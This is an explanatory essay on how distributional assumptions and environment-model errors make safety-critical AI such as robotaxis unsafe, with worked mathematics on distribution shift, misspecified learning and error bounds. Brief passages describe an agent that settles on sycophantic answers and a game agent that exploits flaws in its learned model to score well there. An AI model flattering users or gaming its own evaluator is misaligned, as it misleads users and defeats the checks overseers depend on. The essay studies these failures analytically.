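# Distributional assumptions and modelling errors in safety-critical AI

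## What does an AI system assume about its environment?

In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight gives the customary definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could endanger lives, cause large economic losses or do extensive environmental damage. Pacemakers, flight controls and nuclear plants are among the usual examples. AI now performs some safety-critical tasks, most visibly in cars. Every such AI system acts on a representation of its surroundings that is incomplete and partly wrong. Modelling errors are these gaps and inaccuracies. Distributional assumptions are claims about which conditions a system will meet and how often.

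*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) works through an example that is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, is on a city arterial road with a top speed of 45 miles per hour. It travels in the left lane at about 20 metres per second, passing a line of slow cars in the right lane, any of which might pull out.

The robotaxi's environment is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects: the cars in the queue and their drivers, the road surface, the rain, a pedestrian hidden behind a van, other robotaxis. Sensors measure the environment, and the brakes, steering and motor carry out the robotaxi's decisions. This forms a closed loop, since the car behind slows when the robotaxi slows. The robotaxi's computer has access only to the measurements, not to the state of the environment itself.

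An environment model, sometimes called a "world model", is any representation of what the environment contains and how it changes. Engineers write some of these models by hand, such as equations for how fast a car can stop. Others come from training, such as a neural network that learns from recorded traffic to predict lane changes.

A safety specification is a precise statement of what must never happen, or must happen only with a stated small probability. For the robotaxi, Seshia writes "no collisions" as

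$$G\Big[\bigwedge_{o \in Obj} \mathrm{dist}(x_{AV}, x_o) > 0\Big]$$

where $G$ means "at every moment" and the wedge means "for every object $o$". So the distance to every object must always stay above zero. This is about as simple as specifications get, and it already contains a difficulty, because nobody can list the set $Obj$ of all objects on the road in advance. Seshia therefore swaps in a weaker version that covers only the objects the sensors detect, over a short window of time. The swap is sound only if the sensors pick up everything that matters during that window, which is one more assumption about the environment.

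*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that a proof of safety needs, which are a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to prove. A safety proof for a robotaxi is therefore a statement about the robotaxi in modelled traffic.

### Conditions and their frequencies

A probability distribution over conditions gives each condition a share of the total, such as 70% for dry daylight, 20% for dry darkness and 10% for rain. Real conditions come in combinations, such as rain at night with a cyclist beside a queue, and there are too many to list. Designers therefore drive the road, record what happens and treat the recordings as samples from a distribution that nobody ever observes in full.

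The default assumption in machine learning is that the training data and the data met in use are independent draws from the same distribution. Researchers abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. To see what rests on it, let $x$ be the sensor readings for one car in the right lane, and let $y$ record whether that car moves into the robotaxi's lane within the next two seconds. A predictor $f$ guesses $y$ from $x$, and a loss $l$ scores each guess, from 0 for right to 1 for wrong. Two averages matter:

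$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,l(f(x), y)\,].$$

The empirical risk $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ recorded cases. The true risk $R$ is the average over the whole distribution $p$. Designers can compute only the empirical risk, and what happens on the road depends on the true one. Learning theory connects them. For a finished predictor and $n$ fresh independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

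$$P\big(|\hat R - R| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. The inequality requires only that the test cases be drawn independently from $p$; it uses no facts about traffic or neural networks. If $p$ changes after the test, the inequality still holds for the old distribution but gives no information about the new one.

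The assumption that data are independent and identically distributed can fail in either part. Ten thousand video frames from one sunny afternoon, showing the same few hundred drivers, are far from ten thousand independent draws. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the distribution changes. A car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. But after automated cars are deployed, human drivers get used to them and drive more aggressively around them, so the inference may no longer hold.

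A test can also be worthless even when training and test data come from the same distribution, if that distribution differs from the one the system meets in use. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data for a roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

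Engineers call an input in-distribution when it resembles the data a learned component was trained on. This differs from being inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. For example, a robotaxi company may list light fog as a permitted condition but have hardly any fog in its training data.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Without some limit on what may change, nothing useful follows. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution while every label flips, so that all cats become dogs. No method that looks only at the inputs can tell this from no change at all. Theorists therefore fix one part of the distribution and let another move. The joint distribution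 splits in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the common shifts by which factor changes.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not $p(y \mid x)$. For example, if a new housing estate doubles the traffic on the robotaxi's road, short gaps between cars become common, but a driver who faces a gap of a given length behaves as before. The predictor now works mostly on cases that were rare in training. This is the easiest of the shifts to handle, because designers can retrain with each old example weighted by how much more likely it is now than it was in training. Reweighting only works if every new condition had some chance of appearing in the old data, so it can't prepare the predictor for snow if the training drives could never have included any.

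Label shift changes how often each outcome occurs, $p(y)$, but not the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $p(x \mid y)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls it prior probability shift. For example, when roadworks close the right lane half a mile ahead, many more cars merge left, but a merging car looks the same as before. Suppose 80% of merging cars first drift towards the lane line, as do 5% of the cars that stay in their lane. If 2% of all cars merge, about 25% of drifting cars go on to merge, but if 20% of all cars merge, 80% of drifting cars do. A predictor trained before the roadworks still outputs 25%, so the robotaxi brakes late.

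Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, $p(y \mid x)$, in ways that a new base rate does not explain. For example, local drivers might learn that robotaxis always give way and start pulling into gaps they used to leave. The same sensor readings would then lead to different outcomes than they did a year earlier. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a similar problem for traffic signals, where the same number of waiting vehicles can develop quite differently over the next few minutes once traffic patterns change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type for any system that learns from examples, since no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. Concept shift can also leave no trace in the inputs, so detecting it requires observing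 outcomes. In the robotaxi example, the informative outcomes include near misses.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of theoretical work that weakens the same-distribution assumption. This work bounds the error in the new setting by the error in the old one plus a measure of the shift. To use such a bound, a robotaxi operator would have to measure the shift, and measuring concept shift again requires collecting outcomes from the new setting.

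### Frequencies and bounds

"One mile in 10,000 has roadworks" is a distributional assumption, while "no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s²" is a bound. One car that brakes at 9 m/s² refutes the bound, but only a long count could refute the frequency; a robotaxi meeting roadworks twice in a week is not enough. Designers can use frequencies to estimate average harm, such as crashes per million miles, and bounds to support claims that a harm will never happen, as long as the bounds hold.

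Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced, shows a bound at work. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the rule for following another car. The gap must exceed

$$v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero, if the expression is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, if it accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ the whole time. The third is its stopping distance under comfortable braking at rate $b$. The last is the front car's stopping distance under the hardest braking in the model, $B$. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a$, 4 m/s² for $b$ and 8 m/s² for $B$.

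With both cars at 20 metres per second, the required gap is about 34 metres. In an overview of its standard on such assumptions, the engineering association IEEE (2022) cites a German regulation that lets designers assume cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². That figure raises the gap to about 39 metres. If a robotaxi keeps only 34 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is about five metres too short, and in the worst case under the rule the cars collide unless the robotaxi brakes harder than the rule prescribes.

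*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) considers a race car that brakes at 4g and objects that a bound allowing for such braking would make automated driving overly conservative. In the formula, it increases the gap to about 54 metres, and other drivers would keep filling it. Practical bounds therefore exclude some physically possible events. Hasuo, for example, excludes a front car that stops instantly because a comet hits it. IEEE asks designers to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition includes a claim about frequency. In practice, "no car brakes harder than 8" means that harder braking is rare enough to leave out, and that claim needs to be justified.

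Recorded data can be a weak basis for assumptions about how road users behave. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) took bounds from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s², a quarter of the figure in Hasuo's example, presumably because nobody had to make an emergency stop during the recording.

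### Model errors and unmodelled factors

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that a system's models represent, so the system can reason about them. Unknown unknowns are aspects that the models do not capture.

Whether the next car in the queue will pull out is a known unknown for a robotaxi if its model has a variable for that event and assigns it a probability. If the model assigns 2% and the true rate is 20%, this is a model error, meaning that the model includes the factor but represents it incorrectly. If a mattress slides off a van's roof and the model includes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but not falling cargo, the mattress is an unmodelled factor. Another company's model might include loose cargo but underestimate how often it falls, which would be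 a model error instead.

The distinction matters because a model's uncertainty estimates cover only what is in the model. Engineers who doubt the 2% can widen it to a range, but that doesn't account for the mattress. The model may still compute a 99.9% probability that the lane is clear while the mattress is in the air. Dietterich expects both kinds of problem to persist, and is particularly interested in the unmodelled kind because it would remain even if engineers dealt with everything else.

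Unmodelled factors also explain some distribution shift. In the example of drivers who learn to cut in, the missing variable is how familiar local drivers are with robotaxis. If the predictor had that as an input, the relation between inputs and outcomes could have stayed fixed, and the change would have been covariate shift, which is much easier to handle.

### Parameters, dynamics and variables

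Seshia divides uncertainty about the environment more finely, by how much of the model's structure is in place.

With uncertainty about parameters, designers know which variables matter and which equations govern them, but they don't know some of the values. In Seshia's version of the road, the robotaxi can stop within 40 metres, and only two cars in the queue, A and B, are close enough to matter. His analysis finds the robotaxi safe if A moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5. The analysis contains a parameter error, because it allows two seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes steadily from 20 metres per second over 40 metres needs four. The permitted sideways speeds should therefore be roughly half as large. Parameter errors are typically this easy to fix, because when the equations are right, engineers can measure the missing value and narrow its range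 with more data.

When the dynamics are uncertain, we know the variables but not the equations that govern them. The robotaxi can track the position and speed of every car in the queue, but nobody knows the rule by which a bored driver decides to pull out. Seshia calls this much harder than missing parameters. There is no fixed list of numbers to estimate, and two quite different rules can fit all the recorded traffic but give different predictions for cases outside it. More data of the same kind may never show which is right.

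When the variables themselves are uncertain, designers do not know everything that is in the environment, let alone how it behaves. They cannot collect data on a quantity nobody has thought to record, and they cannot fully check a specification that refers to "every object". Older successes of formal verification avoided this problem. A device driver, for example, interacts with its environment only through an interface that engineers have fully defined, so even an unpredictable environment can act on it only in ways they have listed. Seshia and colleagues point out that for a car in rush-hour city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need.

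## Why can no AI system have a complete model of its environment?

Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. Several arguments lead to that conclusion, some much better than others. The oldest comes from researchers who tried to write common sense as sentences of logic so that a program could deduce what to do.

### Preconditions and consequences

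The robotaxi on the arterial road can stop within 40 metres if the road is dry, the tyres have tread, the brake lines hold, no lorry has spilled diesel on the tarmac, and so on. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed, which is known as the qualification problem. John McCarthy illustrated it in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible, and however long the list gets, someone can always think of another requirement.

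The better-known example, also McCarthy's, is that a car won't start if there is a potato in its tailpipe, which no driver checks for. Thielscher (1996) points out in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* that checking wouldn't rule out a blockage, because the pipe could become blocked while the driver walks round to the car's front door.

The ramification problem is the same difficulty applied to an action's consequences, which nobody can list in full. Researchers partly solved it by writing down an action's direct effects and deriving the rest from general laws. Thielscher's *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* uses a circuit whose bulb is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Flipping the first switch breaks this law, and the program could restore it by changing either the bulb or the second switch. To choose correctly, it needs the further fact that switches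 affect bulbs and not each other. The method therefore finds indirect effects only along causal links that somebody has supplied. When a robotaxi brakes, the car behind slows, a cyclist swerves around that car and a van brakes for the cyclist, but most of those links are not in any database.

Logicians also had to state what an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. With M actions and N properties, a naive description needs almost M × N statements, such as "painting a thing does not move it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical part as more or less solved, by a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise. Philosophers still dispute how a system could work out which facts are relevant to an action. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup.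 Jerry Fodor argued that no limit can be set in advance on what might matter.

McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem was to stop trying to list everything that could prevent an action from working. He proposed circumscription, a rule for jumping to conclusions. A program using it assumes that the only things that can prevent the boat from being used are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If nothing implies that the oars are missing, the program treats the boat as usable until a new fact overturns that conclusion. McCarthy is clear that the conclusion is a conjecture, and that it is correct only if the known facts include all the relevant ones. Circumscription therefore lets a program act on an incomplete model but does not complete it.

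Defaults of this kind also fail when a system relies on them repeatedly. Tenenberg and Weber observe in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* that it is reasonable each morning to assume the car will start. But together these assumptions imply that the car will always start, so there would be no reason to own jump leads. The same reasoning would imply that a robotaxi does not need backup brakes, because on any one trip it is reasonable to assume that the main brakes will work.

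Their alternative is to count failures. Suppose the car starts 95% of the time when the driver turns the key, 70% of the time in cold weather, and 90% in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. All the obstacles that nobody listed, such as a potato in the tailpipe, then add up to the remaining 5%, and the driver doesn't need to know what they are. This has become the standard view, and Michigan Tech's lecture slides *Quantifying Uncertainty* present probability as a summary of the exceptions nobody listed. McCarthy had objected to using probabilities, arguing that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider sea monsters or hidden bridges. That seems right about one-off puzzles, but it has less force for an action that someone repeats every morning, since counting failures doesn't require a list of their causes.

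For safety, however, the 5% figure leaves out a lot. It applies only to the conditions in which someone counted the failures. Thielscher imagines parking in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder", where the figure would be badly wrong and nothing about it would reveal the error. It also doesn't show whether failures cluster. If failures are independent, two attempts in a row fail 0.25% of the time. If every failure is a dead battery, the second attempt fails whenever the first does, so both fail 5% of the time, twenty times as often. An engineer who relies on a second attempt needs to know something about the causes to tell which case is closer to the truth.

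### The price of a larger model

Dietterich also argues that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. He summarises the theory of machine learning, roughly, as

$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}.$$

The most general model of a set of yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether there is a cyclist, is a table with one probability for every combination of answers. With 10 factors there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and because the probabilities must sum to one, 1,023 of them are free parameters. With 30 factors there are $2^{30} - 1$, or about 1.07 billion. A million recorded situations would provide nearly a thousand examples per combination, on average, for the smaller table, but would leave at least 99.9% of the combinations in the larger one with no examples. If Dietterich's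 proportion held exactly, the larger model would need about a million times as much data to reach the same error rate.

The billion-parameter table makes the problem look much harder than it is. Nobody builds environment models with such a table, because many factors are conditionally independent. Two factors are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no information about the other. Wet tarmac and moving windscreen wipers, for example, are roughly conditionally independent given rain. If each of the 30 factors depends directly on at most three others, the model needs at most eight probabilities per factor, or 240 in total, which is less than a quarter of the number in the full table for 10 factors. The parameter count is also a crude measure of complexity, since neural networks with more parameters than training examples often predict new cases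 well.

Treating two failures as independent is an assumption about the environment, and it can be false if the model leaves out a factor that affects both. Suppose a robotaxi's camera and its lidar (a laser scanner) each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. A model that treats the misses as independent predicts that both sensors will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Now suppose that all the misses happen in fog, that 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, and that each sensor misses one in ten of those, independently of the other. Each sensor still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000, a hundred times more often than predicted. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mortgage crisis of 2007 partly to lenders' assumption that defaults on risky loans could not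 become highly correlated.

Structure therefore makes large models practical, but it can't make a model complete, because it only reduces the resources needed to model factors that are already on the list. Only the trade-off in Dietterich's argument still holds. With a fixed amount of data, adding a factor can reduce accuracy more than it improves it, so designers have good reason to leave some factors out and must choose which.

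### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Another argument is based on memory size. A computer with $n$ bits of memory can be in $2^n$ states. If its environment can be in more states than that, at least two environment states must correspond to the same memory contents. A robotaxi's environment includes other robotaxis with computers as large as its own, so it cannot represent the exact states of even two of them.

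This argument is weak on its own. Merging two states that differ only in the position of a raindrop does no harm, and regular parts of the world compress well. For example, a few equations describe the orbits of all the planets. But the argument does imply that the true description of the environment is very likely not among the hypotheses a system can represent, and this changes what learning can achieve.

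A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a weight for each. After every observation it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If the true hypothesis is in the set, then under mild conditions its weight approaches one. If it isn't, the outcome depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a hypothesis $Q$ is from the true distribution $P$:

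$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) relies on a classic result, Berk's theorem, and states that when all of a learner's hypotheses are wrong, the weight ends up on the closest ones, those with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a version for models with infinitely many parameters. If several hypotheses tie, the learner may never settle, as Berk (1966) showed by example in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. A learner that considers only 40% heads and 60% heads for a fair coin, for instance, will swing forever between near-certainty in one and the other.

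The closest hypothesis need not be the safest. Suppose that the car ahead of a robotaxi does one of three things in each encounter, and that the robotaxi has only two hypotheses about how often:

| | No braking | Gentle braking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Hypothesis B | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |

Hypothesis A underestimates the frequency of emergency braking by a factor of ten. Hypothesis B gets that frequency exactly right but overestimates gentle braking, which would make the robotaxi slightly too cautious. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.0014 for A and 0.037 for B. Each encounter raises the log odds in favour of A by the difference, 0.035, on average. After 1,000 encounters, the odds are typically around $10^{15}$ to one in favour of A, the more dangerous hypothesis, because the divergence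 weights each error by how often the situation arises, regardless of the harm the error could cause.

Some learners can avoid this. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies an agent that gives each new observation less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. The agent keeps moving between hypotheses, and the share of time it spends on each one defines a mixture. In the fog example, every hypothesis that treats the sensors as independent is wrong, but a mixture of 99% "neither sensor misses anything" and 1% "each misses one in ten" is exactly right. A Bayesian learner restricted to the independent hypotheses would settle on one of them and never find the correlation. The non-Bayesian agent can find it if some mixture of its hypotheses matches the truth, but the mixture cannot include anything missing from all of those hypotheses, such as a mattress.

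### An environment that reacts

So far the environment has been complicated but indifferent to the system. In practice the system's own actions affect which data it sees, and this can make a wrong model look right. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between a sycophantic answer and a non-sycophantic one. Its model has a single number $\theta$, the chance that a user rewards the sycophantic answer, and takes the chance for the other answer to be $1-\theta$. In reality the two chances, $p_S$ and $p_H$, need not sum to one. If the agent gives the sycophantic answer a share $\pi_S$ of the time and the other a share $\pi_H$, the closest value is

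$$\theta^* = \pi_S\,p_S + \pi_H\,(1-p_H).$$

Suppose users reward 70% of sycophantic answers and 80% of other answers. An agent that always flatters arrives at $\theta^* = 0.7$, infers that the alternative would succeed only 30% of the time, and keeps flattering. An agent that never flatters arrives at $\theta^* = 0.2$ and keeps giving the better answer. Both agents have the same model and the same users, and neither can correct its mistake by collecting more of the same kind of data.

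The environment can also change permanently. Lehman and colleagues describe the future as the product of billions of creative people and institutions, who respond to each other and to machines. Language models fill the web with generated pages, and people and other programs then adjust to them. Even a robot's motors wear unevenly if it turns left more than right, although most training methods treat each run as a fresh start. A model that was complete at release would therefore go out of date, partly because of the release itself. It would also lack things that did not exist when it was released. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that nobody could have given a probability for the invention of the wheel without inventing it.

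### Unquantifiable uncertainty and large models

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning neglects uncertainty in this sense because its formalisms leave it out. They mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The standard version assumes a fixed environment that is the same in training and in use. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways, but someone usually still has to specify in advance what may vary and by how much. Meta-learning, for instance, trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones, but a researcher chooses the distribution the tasks come from.

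Suppose a network learns to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap, and is then given an unknown species whose measurements fall among the edible ones. The network generalises and recommends eating it. A sensible forager would leave it alone, because it is unfamiliar and a mistake could be fatal. Optimisation can increase the danger. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel for its route performs slightly better on every normal flight, so an optimiser given data only from normal flights will remove the reserve fuel.

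Their positive example is biological evolution, which has produced organisms that cope with places their ancestors never encountered, such as the zebra mussels that travelled from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and overran the Great Lakes. Evolution produces many variants, and the ones that fail die, which is an obvious drawback in a model for safety engineering. Even trilobites, which survived for over 200 million years, eventually went extinct.

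Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Tenenberg and Weber's 5% partly supports this view, since a system can assign a probability to "something I haven't thought of". But that probability is little help in deciding what to do when such an event happens.

The more serious challenge comes from large models trained on very broad data, which handle many situations that nobody listed. Lehman and colleagues grant that interpolation in a highly abstract space seems to capture much language-based behaviour, and that many ordinary situations may need nothing more. But they also cite fabricated references, novel prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, fragile agents, and the ARC puzzles, which test skills that training data barely cover and which language models could not solve until shortly before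 the paper was written. They rightly call such failures a moving target, since some of their examples, which date from January 2025, are now outdated. Agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and tasks of that length are full of obstacles that no developer anticipated.

This seems enough to refute the strong claim that training under closed-world assumptions can't produce competence in an open world. It also makes the qualification problem much less serious, at least as a problem about writing lists. A system can handle a factor well even if its designers never listed it. For example, a language model can suggest the potato in the tailpipe because people have written about it for decades.

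Such a model is not necessarily complete, or even nearly so. The network is still finite, its environment still reacts to it, and it can succeed on most unlisted conditions yet fail on a rare one that kills somebody. The network also contains no list that an engineer could read to find out which conditions it covers. Lehman and colleagues raise the further problem that if one car's network can't handle a rare kind of weather, hundreds of cars running the same network may fail on the same day.

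## How does an error in the model lead to an unsafe action?

Many modelling errors are harmless. If a robotaxi's model labels a parked grey van as white, the robotaxi still drives past it in the same way. An error becomes dangerous when it changes the system's choice of action. This happens in three main ways: an optimiser favours options that the error makes look better than they are, small errors accumulate over many steps, or a learned component gives a confident answer to an input unlike anything in its training data.

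### Optimisers find the errors

A planner, the part of a robotaxi's software that chooses where to drive, typically generates many candidate manoeuvres, scores each one with the environment model and picks the one with the highest score. A manoeuvre can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Picking the highest score therefore favours overrated manoeuvres, even when the model's errors average out to zero.

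Suppose the planner compares 1,000 manoeuvres by estimating how much room each would leave around the car. Every manoeuvre would actually leave one metre, but the estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors. The standard deviation is 0.1 metres for the 990 manoeuvres that resemble recorded traffic, and one metre for the ten unusual ones, such as squeezing along the edge of a building site. The highest estimate will be about 1.3 metres among the ordinary manoeuvres and about 2.5 metres among the unusual ones. The planner therefore picks an unusual manoeuvre about 99% of the time, although only 1% of the candidates are unusual, and the car usually gets less than half the estimated room.

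Errors in the model can lead to an unsafe action only if they are larger for some manoeuvres than for others. A model that overestimated the clearance of every manoeuvre by half a metre would still rank them correctly. But a learned model's errors are usually uneven, because it is most accurate where it has the most data.

An optimiser that adjusts its behaviour gradually can do worse than one that picks from a fixed list, because it can keep changing its behaviour in whatever direction the model overrates. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing. With the least random version of the model, it averaged 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game,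 slightly worse than the 210 that random actions achieved. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, the agent could no longer rely on such errors. At the best level of randomness, it scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

Adding a safety constraint does not remove the problem if the planner checks it with the same model. Optimal plans also tend to sit at the constraint's limit. A robotaxi that minimises travel time will follow the car ahead at exactly 34 metres, the minimum under Hasuo's example values, with no extra distance in case that car brakes harder than the model allows for.

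### Small errors accumulate

Suppose the robotaxi's model predicts that a car in the next lane will hold its speed, but the car is accelerating at 0.5 m/s². The predicted position is wrong by 25 centimetres after one second and by four metres after four seconds, which is the time the robotaxi needs to stop.

The simulation lemma bounds the total damage such errors can do. It goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) and now has several forms. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$ and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size, where the discount $\gamma$ is below one. The value $V$ of a policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions, is the expected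 discounted total of its rewards, which can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Now let a model have the same states, actions, rewards and discount, but different transition probabilities $\hat P$. The lemma requires that the L1 error, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and every action:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

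Then for any fixed policy and any starting state, the value $\hat V$ computed in the model satisfies

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the model's rewards are also wrong, by up to $\varepsilon_r$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof splits the error into what goes wrong in the next step and what goes wrong later. In one step the model can put at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong states, and each misplaced unit of probability can cost at most the whole value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The later error is the same kind of error one step on, so it counts for $\gamma$ times as much. If $\Delta$ is the largest error from any starting state, then

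$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to be wrong and also makes each mistake last longer.

With a discount of 0.99 and an L1 error of 0.01, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / (2 \times 0.0001) = 49.5$, out of a maximum value of 100. So if a model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, the lemma guarantees only that the error in value is at most about half the maximum. With a discount of 0.9, the same model error gives a bound of 0.45 out of 10, or 4.5%.

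Most systems would have a gap far below 49.5, because the bound has to cover the worst possible environment. For example, a model might predict that the robotaxi drives safely forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 100, when in reality it has a 0.5% chance at each step of a crash that ends all further reward. The L1 error is exactly 0.01, and the true value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.995)$, or about 66.9, so the gap is 33.1. No model with this L1 error can produce a larger gap, because the real and modelled futures can be paired so that they agree for the first $t$ steps with probability at least $0.995^t$. The bound is 16.4 higher because its proof still counts losses from new errors after all future reward has already been counted as lost.

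The ability to recover from an error reduces the gap even more. If the crash is replaced by a wrong turn that loses ten steps of reward on average, the gap falls from 33.1 to about 4.3. Most of driving allows this kind of recovery, because the car measures its surroundings again many times a second and corrects its plan. But a safety analysis is about collisions, which the car can't undo by correcting its plan.

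The lemma can also be too optimistic when its conditions don't hold. It needs a limit on the model's error in every state the policy can reach, but tests on recorded traffic measure the average error in familiar situations. They therefore provide little information about the states a planner reaches if it seeks out unusual manoeuvres. The lemma also assumes that the model contains all the states, so it doesn't cover a mattress that the model can't represent. Finally, it applies to a fixed policy. If the system chooses its policy by optimising in the model, the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate that of the chosen one. This doubles the bound on the loss to 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

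When a system learns to drive by copying humans, a small steering mistake takes the car slightly out of position, where there are fewer examples to copy, and this makes the next mistake more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a system errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert visits, its extra loss over $T$ steps can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$. For an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10 and $\varepsilon T$ is 0.1.

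### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier divides its confidence among a fixed list of classes, and the shares must add up to 100%. Unless the list includes a "none of these" class, the classifier must divide all its confidence among the known classes, even when the object belongs to none of them.

Suppose a very simple classifier has learned to tell cars from pedestrians by their width. The pedestrians in its training data were about 0.5 metres wide and the cars about 1.8 metres, and training produced the rule

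$$\log\frac{P(\text{car})}{P(\text{pedestrian})} = 5\,(w - 1.2),$$

where $w$ is the width in metres. A typical car gets a log ratio of 3, which means 95% confidence. A tree trunk lying four metres across the road gets a log ratio of 14, or about 99.9999%. The classifier is more confident about the trunk than about any car it was trained on, because the trunk is further from the dividing line. If the planner trusts the label, it may predict that the trunk will soon drive away.

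Real networks use millions of measurements instead of one, but a very common type, the ReLU network, is made of linear pieces and behaves the same way far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019) that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input eventually pushes such a network's confidence in some class towards 100%. A camera can't produce arbitrarily large inputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that every strange object on a road gets a confident label. In practice many get an uncertain label, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

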